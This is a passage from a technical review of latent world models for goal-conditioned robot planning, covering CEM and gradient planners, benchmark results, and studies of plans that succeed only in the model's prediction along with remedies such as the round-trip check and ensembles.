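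One of the test tasks is Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Planning goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state of 192 numbers, and the goal image into another, $z_g$.
2. CEM draws 300 candidate sequences from a Gaussian distribution. Each contains 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent state after the first block, then uses that prediction to compute the next, until it reaches the end of the fifth block.
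4. The planner scores each candidate by the squared distance between its last predicted state and the goal, $\lVert\hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$.
5. It keeps the 30 candidates with the smallest distances, refits the distribution to them and returns to step 2, for up to 30 rounds.
6. The agent executes all 25 actions, takes a new image and plans again.

The planner scores up to 9,000 imagined futures per search, and each search takes less than a second. The test allows 50 actions, so the agent gets two searches per problem. To change the goal, the user supplies another image, which changes only the 192 numbers in $z_g$.

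Maes and colleagues also tried gradient-based planners. On Push-T, the best of these solved 84% of problems, compared with 96% for CEM. Plain gradient descent solved 26%.

### Four latent models

The earliest of the four models is *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It predicts the features that an existing image encoder, DINOv2, computes for small patches of each image. Zhou, Pan and colleagues froze the encoder's weights and trained the predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the model would not depend on the behaviour of an agent learning one task. They tested the planner on mazes, a room divided by a wall, a robot arm, Push-T, a rope and a pile of particles. On the hardest tasks, it improved on earlier methods' success by 45% on average.

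Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to real robots with V-JEPA 2-AC, described in *V-JEPA 2*. They pretrained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. They then ran the planner on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings. In three reaching tests, the gripper ended less than 4 cm from its target. The arm could also grasp and move objects. All the systems compared reached target positions reliably, but their results differed more when the arm had to handle an object.

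Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, varied the parts of such systems one at a time and combined the best choices into a model they call a JEPA-WM. The cross-entropy method (CEM) with squared distance was the best planner overall.

| Model | Encoder | Data with recorded actions | Rewards in training | Planner |
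|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2, frozen | Trajectories from each simulated environment | None | CEM |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | V-JEPA 2, frozen | Under 62 hours of robot-arm video | None | CEM, replanning after every action |
| JEPA-WM | DINOv2 or DINOv3, frozen | Simulated trajectories or robot-arm video | None | CEM |
| LeWM | Trained with the predictor | 10,000 to 20,000 episodes per task | None | CEM, replanning after 25 actions |

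Terver and colleagues also measured the two older models. They retrained V-JEPA 2-AC after correcting an error in its loss. The scores below are success rates in percent, except in the last row.

| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC, retrained | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6 | – | 83.9 |
| Wall | 64.1 | – | 78.8 |
| Push-T | 66.0 | – | 70.2 |
| Simulated arm, reaching | 44.8 | – | 58.2 |
| Simulated arm, reaching past a wall | 35.1 | – | 41.6 |
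| Simulated kitchen, reaching | 19.1 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Simulated kitchen, placing an object | 21.7 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| Real arm, similarity to recorded actions | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The kitchen results are the least certain, with error margins of 7 to 17 points. The last row shows how closely the planned actions match recorded ones, so a high score does not prove that the arm would have reached the goal.

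LeWM succeeded in 96% of Push-T problems, compared with 92% for DINO-WM, but these rates are not comparable with those in the table because they come from a different test. Maes and colleagues used 50 trajectories, with goals that the agent could reach in 25 steps, whereas Terver and colleagues averaged over 96 episodes at each of several stages late in training. The difference in tests probably explains why DINO-WM's rate is only 66% in the table.

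DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWM at moving a cube with a simulated arm. LeWM also did worse on the simplest task, Two-Room, where a dot has to pass through a door. A linear formula could recover the dot's position almost exactly from LeWM's latent states, so missing information does not explain the failures. Maes and colleagues suggest that the predictor or the planning procedure may be the cause.

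A success rate measured with replanning does not show how often a single search ends in a plan that works only in the model's prediction. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested released versions of three of these models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. The final plan failed on 0% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved.

### Reward-free training on goal-directed data

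None of the four losses contains a reward, but goals shaped much of the data. The Push-T data for LeWM are 20,000 expert episodes. In the Two-Room data, a simple program steers the dot straight to the door and then to its target, with some noise. A policy trained by reinforcement learning produced the data for the two-jointed arm. Terver and colleagues collected data for two of their simulated arm tasks by training TD-MPC2 agents, which learn from rewards.

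As with the half-cheetah that only ran forward, the goals pursued during data collection can limit such a model. The limit is looser here because the target often changes between episodes. In the Two-Room data, the dot travels to many different places in the second room, so the data favour a family of goals. But the dot always takes nearly the same route, and the data contain few examples of it pushing into a corner or crossing a room without heading for the door or a target.

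Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC on more varied recordings, about 23,000 clips of robot arms that people steered by remote control. They did not check which attempts had succeeded. Failed attempts show the effects of actions that a skilled operator would avoid, and a planner may well consider those actions.

### What broad video adds

Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder by hiding parts of each video and having the model predict their latent states from the visible parts. The videos show how a cup moves when someone lifts it, but contain no record of the commands that would make a robot lift it. The model learned the effects of commands only from robot recordings, whose total length is about 1/16,000 that of the videos. Each command consists of seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening over a quarter of a second. During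 planning, Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the recordings.

Pretraining thus reduces how much robot data the encoder needs to recognise objects and scenes, but the world model still needs data on the actions. Terver and colleagues trained models on 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% of each dataset, and planning improved with more data in every environment where they tested on the same kind of data as they trained on. On real robot video, planning was still clearly improving at 100%.

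Terver and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on different frozen encoders of equal size. The DINO encoders, which learn from still images, gave better plans than the V-JEPA encoders, which learn from video. They attribute this to DINO's sharper separation of objects, which makes it easier to predict how each object moves. The newer DINO encoder, DINOv3, helped only on realistic images. Larger models helped on real robot data but not in simple simulations. LeWM did well on Push-T without any pretraining.

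Pretraining can widen the range of goals that a latent state can represent. In the cube task, Maes and colleagues trained small networks to predict physical quantities from each model's latent states. For the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis, the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values when they used DINO-WM's pretrained features, but only 0.21 when they used LeWM's. A planner has difficulty aiming for a particular rotation if the latent states barely reflect it.

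*AdaJEPA* (2026) relies less on the initial robot data because it continues to train the model during use. After each action, it updates the model on the observed transition and then replans. This means the model can adapt to an unfamiliar scene, but it no longer stays fixed when the goal changes, and its newest data come from pursuing the current goal.

### Planning with generated video

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) presents a robot planner that uses a vision-language model to judge generated video, so the user can give the goal in words.

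Zhang and colleagues' video model receives the robot's future movement as pictures. A program computes the joint positions that the planned actions would produce, then draws the arm as a skeleton from each camera's viewpoint. The network does not have to learn how commands move the arm, so training can focus on how the objects respond. They expect this to help with movements absent from the training data.

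The search begins when a vision-language model proposes a simple step, such as moving to a position or closing the gripper. The video model generates a video of the result, and the vision-language model checks it for mistakes. For example, if the gripper is about to hit the rim of a basket, the vision-language model raises the target position. The planner then tries a grid of nearby targets and generates a video for each one. If a learned grasping policy is available, the video also shows what that policy would do from there. The vision-language model picks the best outcome, the robot carries out the action, and the process repeats.

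Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on real robots, where it did better than policies trained by imitation and planners based on a vision-language model. The tests included tasks with several stages, new arrangements of objects, and real-robot tasks without any expert demonstrations. Imitation policies often stalled after the first stage of a long task, or reached for the place where an object had been during training. However, the results measure the whole system rather than the learned world model alone, because a vision-language model supplies the planner with good first guesses and the arm's geometry is exact.

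Their error analysis separates these contributions for one planning step. Let $Q(a^*)$ be the value of the best target and $Q(\hat a)$ that of the chosen one. Under some regularity conditions, and leaving out constants,

$$Q(a^*)-Q(\hat a)\;\lesssim\; h\,N^{-1/d}+\big[\epsilon_{\text{proposal}}-h_{\text{global}}-h\big]_+ +\epsilon_{\text{feedback}}+\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\epsilon_{\text{ranking}} .$$

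Here $N$ is the number of candidates in the local search, $h$ is the radius of that search, $h_{\text{global}}$ is how far the earlier correction can move the target, and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the target. The bracket is zero if the first proposal lies within reach of the two searches. Halving the first term takes eight times as many candidates in three dimensions and would take about 34 million times as many in 25, which is why the planner searches over target positions rather than long sequences of motor commands. The last three terms do not depend on $N$, so a larger search cannot reduce the bound below them. Zhang and colleagues do not assume that these errors are small, so the formula does not guarantee good performance.

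### Planning compared with imitation over many tasks

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when planning needs less data than imitation. Suppose that $M$ tasks share the same finite environment and differ only in their rewards. Each learner gets $K$ episodes. The imitation learner is given expert actions for each task but no rewards. The planner chooses how to explore, without expert actions, and estimates the transitions before it is given the reward for each task.

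The planner's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there is a set of tasks on which the average loss is at least about

$$\min\!\left(T,\;\frac{T\,|S|\,M}{K}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The reason for the difference is that every transition the planner observes is useful for all $M$ tasks, whereas an expert action shows only what to do in its own task. With the episodes spread evenly, each task gets just $K/M$ demonstrations.

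By this argument, planning is better only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly $T^4|S||A|/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the acceptable loss. With 10 steps, 100 states, two actions and $\eta=0.5$, that is four million tasks. This threshold corresponds to the amount of exploration that the original procedure of Jin and colleagues needs. The smaller requirement that Ridel and Cohen proved lowers it to $T^2|S||A|/\eta$, or 40,000 tasks. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

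The result also depends on the planner choosing its own exploration policy to gather data from the whole environment. Robot datasets usually contain demonstrations or remote-controlled movements, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a model trained on those. It also doesn't cover a planner that has to learn each reward separately. Such a planner would face the same penalty for the number of tasks as imitation. Zhang and colleagues use the vision-language model to avoid learning each reward separately, but the theorem assumes that the reward is correct.

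A second theorem replaces the finite list of states with known features of states, actions and tasks. The planner's loss is then proportional to $1/(\kappa\sqrt K)$, where $\kappa$ measures how well the best exploration policy can vary every combination of features. If some combination hardly varies under any policy, $\kappa$ is close to zero and the theorem guarantees very little. Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which the best action changes so often from task to task that a class of simple policies cannot represent the right choices, however many demonstrations they are trained on. A planner can still find those choices because it works out the best action separately for each task.

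### Actions missing from the recordings

A recording shows what happened after the action someone took. CEM compares hundreds of other actions from the same state, and the data contain no outcome for most of them. In the cart example, every run to the left mark ends with a push to the right, which brings the cart to rest. A model trained only on these runs could learn either that the push stops the cart or that the mark does, because both fit the data. If a new reward penalized energy use, a planner whose model had learned that the mark stops the cart would leave out the last push, and the cart would roll past the mark.

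In *FIRM-WM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this gap with a second kind of training data. They pick moments from recorded episodes, reset the simulator to the recorded physical state and run several alternative action sequences from there. The new data covers fewer states than the ordinary recordings, but includes many actions from each state instead of one. To check the resets, they replayed the original actions from 1,210 of them. In 95% of cases, the result differed from the recording by less than 15% of the largest error that still counts as success.

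They also split the latent state in two. The first part, the configuration, contains named quantities such as positions and joint angles, and the distance to the goal depends only on these. The second part holds 128 numbers for velocity, contact and anything else that the model needs for prediction. With the same CEM search for both models, the success rates were:

| Task | LeWM | FIRM-WM |
|---|---|---|
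| Two-Room | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Two-jointed arm | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Moving a cube | 70.0% | 88.0% |

FIRM-WM is also smaller than LeWM, with about 3 million weights instead of 15 million, and plans 2 to 12 times faster. The alternative actions may not account for the whole improvement, because FIRM-WM, unlike LeWM, also learns from physical labels and measures distance in physical units.

The method needs no reward, but it needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state. An engineer could approximate this on a real robot by putting every object back by hand, but this would not work for a state in which something is moving. The physical labels, like the named symbols of Tamassia and colleagues, restrict the goals to properties that the designer chose in advance.

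### How arbitrary the goals are

An image goal covers a small part of what a reward can express. For a planner that uses squared distance, the score of a plan is

$$-\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2=-\lVert\hat z_H\rVert^2+2\,z_g\cdot\hat z_H-\lVert z_g\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the same for every goal, and the last is the same for every plan. Changing the goal therefore changes the ranking of plans only through $z_g\cdot\hat z_H$, a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the final state. The score depends only on that final state, so a user cannot ask the robot to save energy, move gently or keep its gripper away from a person on the way. The user also cannot ask it to run, since running is a continuing movement and not a final position. A single image does not show speed, so passing the right-hand mark at one metre per second looks the same as standing there.

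A goal image also specifies too much. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf may not care where the arm ends up, but the image shows the arm, so its position affects the planning cost. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that the cost may therefore fail to reflect how close an object is to its target. Their method, SCALE, reshapes the latent space to reduce this problem and achieved higher success rates than LeWM in manipulation and navigation.

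The encoder can also limit planning, because it may omit relevant information even when the loss contains no reward. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that a LeWM-style regulariser can prevent collapse while the encoder still omits physical quantities needed for planning. Adding physical labels to the training improved both prediction and planning. In LeWM's cube task, the cube's position was almost perfectly recoverable from the latent state, but the correlation for its rotation about the vertical axis was only 0.16. For DINO-WM it was 0.30. Given a goal image of a rotated cube, a planner using either model would probably put the cube in the right place at the wrong angle.

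Colour may be another weak point for LeWM. The model's prediction error rose sharply when Maes and colleagues suddenly moved an object in a recording to a random place. It rose much less when they changed the object's colour, and that increase was not statistically significant. This suggests that colour has little effect on the latent state. If so, the planner would have trouble choosing between two objects that differ only in colour.

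Written instructions allow a wider range of goals. A vision-language model given a whole predicted video can check conditions along the way, such as avoiding a collision, and can ignore details that are not in the instruction. It can misinterpret the video, and it cannot check anything invisible, such as grip force.

Short planning horizons are a separate restriction. Maes and colleagues list them among the limits of LeWM, whose plans cover 25 steps. V-JEPA 2-AC needs intermediate goal images for longer tasks. To pick up an object and put it elsewhere, it works for 4 steps towards an image of the object in the gripper, 10 towards one of the object near its destination, and 4 towards one of the final result. Whoever chooses the images therefore decides the order of the stages, and the planner only works out the movements between them. Two 2026 papers by Wancong Zhang and colleagues, both cited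 in *CriticJEPA* (2026), propose hierarchical world models for longer visual tasks.

Part of the difficulty may come from how planners score long plans. A planner that frequently replans carries out only the beginning of each plan, but the usual score depends only on the end. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this mismatch can make a LeWM-style model look worse than it is. Scoring the predicted state at the moment of replanning fixed the problem on Push-T and Two-Room. On a broader set of tasks, adding up the distances along the plan helped substantially.

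Most test goals also lie close to the training data. Maes and colleagues take the starting state from a recorded trajectory and the goal from about 25 steps later in the same trajectory, so the dataset contains a solution to every problem. A high success rate shows that the planner can find a way between two nearby recorded states, which is much easier than reaching a state that no one recorded. Terver and colleagues likewise take the Push-T, kitchen and real-arm goals from recordings, and the goals for two simulated arm tasks from an expert policy.

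In harder tests, Zhou and colleagues combine arbitrary starting states with randomly chosen goals, and DINO-WM often succeeds. Terver and colleagues choose random goals for the maze and wall tasks, where their model succeeds 84% and 79% of the time, respectively. But these environments are small enough that a modest dataset can cover most of the places in them. The simulated kitchen better shows what happens farther from the data, because the models had learned only from real robot video. The best success rate there was about 25% for reaching and 33% for placing an object.

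## Plans that reach the goal only in the model's prediction

A planner that keeps searching after it has found a working plan may replace that plan with one that fails. To see how often this happens, Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every round of a single search.

### More search, worse plans

In their main tests, Tian and colleagues ran DINO-WM on 148 problems from the Wall task, in which an agent has to cross a wall through a door. They ran LeWM on 200 problems each from the cube task and Two-Room. CEM ran for 30 rounds with 300 candidates per round, as in the LeWM planner described earlier. After each round, they executed the mean of CEM's distribution from the starting state and computed the planner's cost for both the predicted final state and the frame that the simulator reached.

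On Wall, the plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling, while the median true cost rose after round 11. The success rate fell less on the other tasks, from 68% to 64% for the cube and from 80% to 77% in Two-Room.

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if it reaches the goal according to the world model but fails when executed. In 61 Wall problems and 21 cube problems, they could compare the final plan, which failed, with an earlier plan that worked. The final plan had the lower predicted cost every time, so the search had moved to a worse plan because the model underestimated its cost. This is the selection effect described earlier.

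### The adversarial rate

To compare planners, they define the *adversarial rate*:

$$\text{adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{problems solved after some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved after some round}} .$$

They measured it for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which, unlike CEM, averages all the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs. The numbers in brackets are counts of solved problems on which the final plan failed.

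| Task | World model | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Two-jointed arm | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| Two-Room | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Push-T | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
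| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| Maze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

The rate varies widely between tasks, even for one model. When CEM planned with DINO-WM on Wall, more than half of the plans that reached the goal in the model's prediction failed to reach it in the environment. None failed this way on Push-T or in the maze, but those results come from about 50 problems each, so the true rate on either task could be as high as about 6%.

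The rate also measures something different from the fall in success. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems after at least one round, but only about 83 after its best round and 58 at the end. Stopping every run at that best round would still have left about 39 of the 122 unsolved. The rate excludes the 26 problems that CEM never solved, although some of those failures may also have been adversarial. It may include some problems where the plan barely succeeded and a slight change made it fail.

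### Why simple filters miss these plans

Some adversarial plans contain larger actions than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the range of the data lowered CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised final success from 39% to 52%. On the cube task, where only 3% of actions had been out of range, the rate stayed at 16%, so most of the adversarial plans there failed because the model mispredicted a combination of actions that were each within range.

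In Two-Room, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. A low adversarial rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good planner, since a planner that rarely reaches the goal even in the model's prediction will also have a low rate.

Another option is to look for signs of failure in the predicted states. Tian and colleagues measured how well several scores separated failing plans from working ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on the cube task. The best of several other measures of unfamiliarity scored 0.56 and 0.63.

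These scores do poorly because the planner has already selected plans whose last predicted state resembles the goal, which is an ordinary image. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real frame. Scores based on the size of the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, at up to 0.63, but reached only 0.56 on the cube task.

### The round-trip check

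The predicted states can look realistic even when the planned actions would not produce them. Tian and colleagues' *round-trip check* looks for a mismatch between the two:

1. Before planning, the engineer trains a small network on the world model's training data. It takes the latent states at the start and end of a block of five actions and estimates the sum of those actions.
2. During the search, the world model predicts the states for each candidate plan as usual.
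3. The small network estimates the sum of the actions in each block from the predicted states.
4. The planner compares each estimate with the sum of the planned actions. The average squared difference over the blocks is the mismatch $r(a)$.
5. The planner ranks the candidates by

$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. Dividing by the spread of the mismatch makes the weight $\beta$ independent of the units.

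The check uses sums of actions because two states five actions apart often do not determine the individual actions between them. For example, if a dot moves by the amount of each action, the blocks (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) take it to the same place. A network trained on both equally often would minimise its error by predicting their average, and the check would then penalise either plan even if the world model was exactly right. In Two-Room, a network could predict the sums almost perfectly ($R^2=0.96$) but predicted single actions no better than always using their mean.

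*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had introduced a similar penalty that compares every action separately. Tian and colleagues tested their own version of that penalty against the round-trip check. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with CEM.

| Method | Wall | Cube | Two-Room | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | Two-Room, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 39 | 64 | 77 | 88 | 70 | 85 |
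| With penalty on each action | 64 | 71 | 78 | 76 | 75 | 83 |
| With round-trip check | 76 | 79 | 81 | 89 | 81 | 87 |

On Wall, the check lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. The small network took only 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for the cube task, and it added only 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time, respectively. With JEPA-WM and MPPI, success on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. It rose only from 37% to 41% on the two-jointed arm, where the actions are joint torques, whose effects do not simply add up over a block.

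Tian and colleagues also measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates appeared in their true costs. On Wall, this share fell from 85% at round 10 to 44% at round 20 with CEM alone, but was still 80% at round 20 with the check. In the earlier Gaussian example, the share was constant, so more search always helped on average. With CEM alone, it may have fallen because the remaining candidates became similar in true cost while the model's errors on them still varied.

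The check gave 76% on Wall. Stopping the search early gave 56%, penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 61%, and tripling the number of candidates without the check gave 45%.

The check did not help planners that already had a low adversarial rate. Success fell from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on Push-T, and from 100% to 92% with DINO-WM in the maze. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems, and not using the check if the rate is low.

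A plan can also pass the check and still fail. If the model correctly predicts an arm's movement but wrongly predicts that a cube will move with it, the arm's movement alone may be enough to recover the actions, so the plan would pass. The gain on the cube task suggests that the check catches some of these errors or that many of the errors on that task involve the arm.

### Wrong labels in the Wall data

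The high rate for DINO-WM on Wall has an unusual cause, a mismatch in the released data between the images and the stored positions, both of which the model learns from. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both scales, so it predicts that an action changes the position by half the true amount. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

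Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the held-out position labels had the same error. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, CEM's adversarial rate fell to 5% and its success rate rose to 82%. The label errors explain most of the failures, since the same fine-tuning with the original labels reached only 42% success on a set of 50 problems, compared with 84% with the corrected labels.

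The most striking result is therefore better evidence of the effect of a consistent mistake in the data than of how often a well-trained model is exploited. But LeWM, which learns without position labels, still had adversarial rates of 16% on the cube task and 47% on the two-jointed arm.

### When the planner misses a plan that the model would prefer

A plan can fail without exploiting the model's errors. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted costs of the candidates tried in each failed search with that of a solution they already knew. If the known solution had a lower predicted cost than every candidate, the search had never found it, and they call this a *search failure*. If the model ranked any candidate at least as high as the known solution, they call it a *scoring failure*.

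With DINO-WM, CEM failed on 25 of 64 Wall problems. In 19 of these, a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than any candidate in CEM's last round, so CEM would have made the right choice if it had sampled that path. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding, because a final plan can have a lower predicted cost than an earlier plan that worked, but a higher one than a solution CEM never tried. But it means that model error is only part of the explanation on Wall. The planners also differed. CEM kept 10 candidates per round in one study and 30 in the other, and it solved 61% of the problems here compared with 39% in Tian and colleagues' study.

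The results were very different on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. CEM with DINO-WM failed on 67 of 112 problems, and none of these was a search failure. Jia and colleagues then calculated the planner's cost from the images actually reached in the simulator. On the 0.5-to-1 scale above, this cost separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, while the cost of the predicted images scored 0.54. Distance to the goal was therefore a good measure of success on these tasks, and the errors were in the predictions.

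Searching with four times as many candidates confirmed the difference. On Push-T, where most failures were search failures, success with DINO-WM rose from 62 to 70 of 96 problems. On Meta-World, the predicted cost fell on 108 of 112 problems, but the number solved dropped from 45 to 43. Searching less did not help on Meta-World either. In a smaller test, CEM solved 13 of 28 problems with 300 candidates per round and 9 with 30, and all its failures were still scoring failures.

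### Planners that follow gradients

A planner that follows the world model's gradient can find errors in the model that random sampling would probably miss, as in the half-cheetah tests of Boney and colleagues. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a planner called GRASP.

GRASP starts with a rough path of intermediate states from the current image to the goal, then adjusts both the states and the actions until each state matches the model's prediction from the one before. The computer can evaluate all the steps in parallel instead of waiting for each prediction before making the next.

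The planner can make two steps match by changing a state in a way that has no physical meaning. Psenka and colleagues give examples of states far from the goal where a tiny change made the model predict that doing nothing would reach the goal in one step. Such changes are much like adversarial attacks on an image classifier.

Their remedy is to ignore the gradient with respect to the state that enters the world model, while keeping the gradient with respect to the action. GRASP minimises

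$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert \hat f(\mathrm{sg}(s_t),a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert^2+w\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert \hat f(\mathrm{sg}(s_t),a_t)-s_g\rVert^2 ,$$

where $s_g$ is the goal, $w$ is a weight, and sg again marks a value that the gradient calculation treats as fixed. The first term moves each state towards the model's prediction from the previous state. By itself, it would let the path settle wherever the current actions lead. The second term therefore draws every predicted step towards the goal. GRASP also adds random noise to the states so that the search can escape from paths that run into obstacles.

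However, Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable loss can both ignore the state gradients and have only paths that are physically consistent under the model as its minima. GRASP therefore pauses its search every 100 steps to run some ordinary gradient descent on the actions, through the whole chain of predictions, which brings the state gradients back in. Without these pauses, success on Push-T over 40 steps was 1.6% instead of 59.0%.

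On the same task, restoring the state gradients in the main loss lowered success from 59.0% to 46.6%. CEM succeeded slightly more often than GRASP at 40 steps (61.4%) but less often at 50 (30.2% compared with 43.4%). These figures are weak evidence about exploitation, because Psenka and colleagues state that all their metrics measure success under the learned world model, so an adversarial plan would count as a success. The remedy helps the planner find plans that score well under the model, but only executing them would show whether fewer are adversarial.

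### Does replanning solve the problem?

On Wall, the round-trip check raised the share of problems solved by CEM's first plan from 54% to 66%. After one round of replanning, the totals were 88% without the check and 89% with it, so the totals alone don't show the improvement in first plans.

Part of this recovery may be due to the short search, because the standard Wall test stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. The 88% is therefore not evidence that replanning can make up for a 30-round search. On the cube task, CEM with replanning solved 70% of the problems, and 81% with the check added. A misplaced cube may be harder to recover from than a wrong turn in the Wall task.

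*ACID* also reports gains with replanning. Its penalty raised LeWM's success on the two-jointed arm from 76% to 88%. On the cube task and Push-T, the gain was 4 percentage points, which is only two problems in the 50-problem test that LeWM's developers used.

Replanning more often does not necessarily help much. Jia and colleagues ran DINO-WM on 65 Push-T problems. A single CEM plan solved 47, and replanning after every five actions solved 50. When the planner could also choose from recorded action sequences at each step, it solved 62. Most failures on Push-T were search failures, and many of them remained when the planner repeated the same search.

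In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of one longer search when the agent replans afterwards. The planner used a small learned network to improve its actions from the gradients of a LeWM-type model, and replanned after every five actions. Chen varied the number of improvement steps at a single decision and used eight at every later one. With 4, 8 and 12 steps at that decision, the agent solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 problems. In both cases where success turned to failure, the longer search had found a plan with a lower predicted cost, and later replanning did not prevent the failure. However, both cases came from the same scene, out of only eight tested. Chen does not identify the cause, since the distance measure or the later decisions could also be responsible.

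Replanning is least useful when the new observation does not correct the model's error. Suppose a world model predicts that a robot can push through a wall. The robot pushes, does not move, and takes another image of the same scene. A fixed model makes the same prediction again, so the next search can return the same plan. Replanning also cannot undo the damage if the first plan breaks something or drops an object out of reach.

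### Changing the goal within one task

These studies vary the goal within one family of tasks and do not compare a familiar reward with an unfamiliar one. On Wall, for example, the agent gets a new starting point and destination but must still reach a place shown in an image. The adversarial rates therefore show that exploitation can be common without an unusual goal, but not whether a reward swap would make it more common.

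A small experiment by Jia and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They took 32 Push-T problems and moved the goal from 30 to 60 steps away, without changing the world model. With DINO-WM, 13 of CEM's 25 failures were scoring failures, compared with 3 of 20 in their tests with nearer goals. With JEPA-WM, only 1 of 19 was. A more distant goal can change why the planner fails, at least with one of the models. But it also requires a longer plan, over which prediction errors accumulate, so the result may not be due to how familiar the goal was. Separating the effect of familiarity from that of plan length would require comparing the adversarial rates for goals that are common and rare in the training data, all at the same distance.

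## Methods that limit exploitation, and the goals they rule out

The round-trip check penalises plans whose predicted states do not match their actions, and a shorter horizon gives prediction errors fewer steps to accumulate over. Most other remedies either keep the planner close to the training data or correct the world model where the planner has gone wrong. An engineer who wants to change the reward needs to know whether a remedy will still work afterwards, and which new goals the planner can still reach with it.

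### Averaging over several world models

An early remedy, used by Chua and colleagues in PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), is to plan with several world models at once. As *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes, PETS scores an action sequence by making many copies of the current state, called particles, and drawing a next state for each from the distributions that the models predict. It repeats this until the end of the plan, then averages the total reward over the particles. On half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one standard model-free method and 125 times fewer than another. This comparison doesn't measure how much PETS exploited its models.

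Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a plan outside the data had a predicted return of 2 and a true return of −1, while the best of 100 familiar plans earned 0.99. Suppose each of five networks predicts either 2 or −1 for such a plan.

| Networks that predict 2 | Average prediction | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
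| 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When a planner averages five networks' scores for a plan and only one network overrates it, the average is low enough for the planner to reject the plan. If four networks overrate it, the planner rejects it only if it also subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the networks. If all five make the same mistake, neither averaging nor the penalty helps.

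Nothing in the ensemble depends on the reward, so it needs no change after a reward swap.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of records and cannot collect more, so that no new experience can correct the model. Their agent trains inside the world model on a penalised reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

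where $u$ estimates the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of error.

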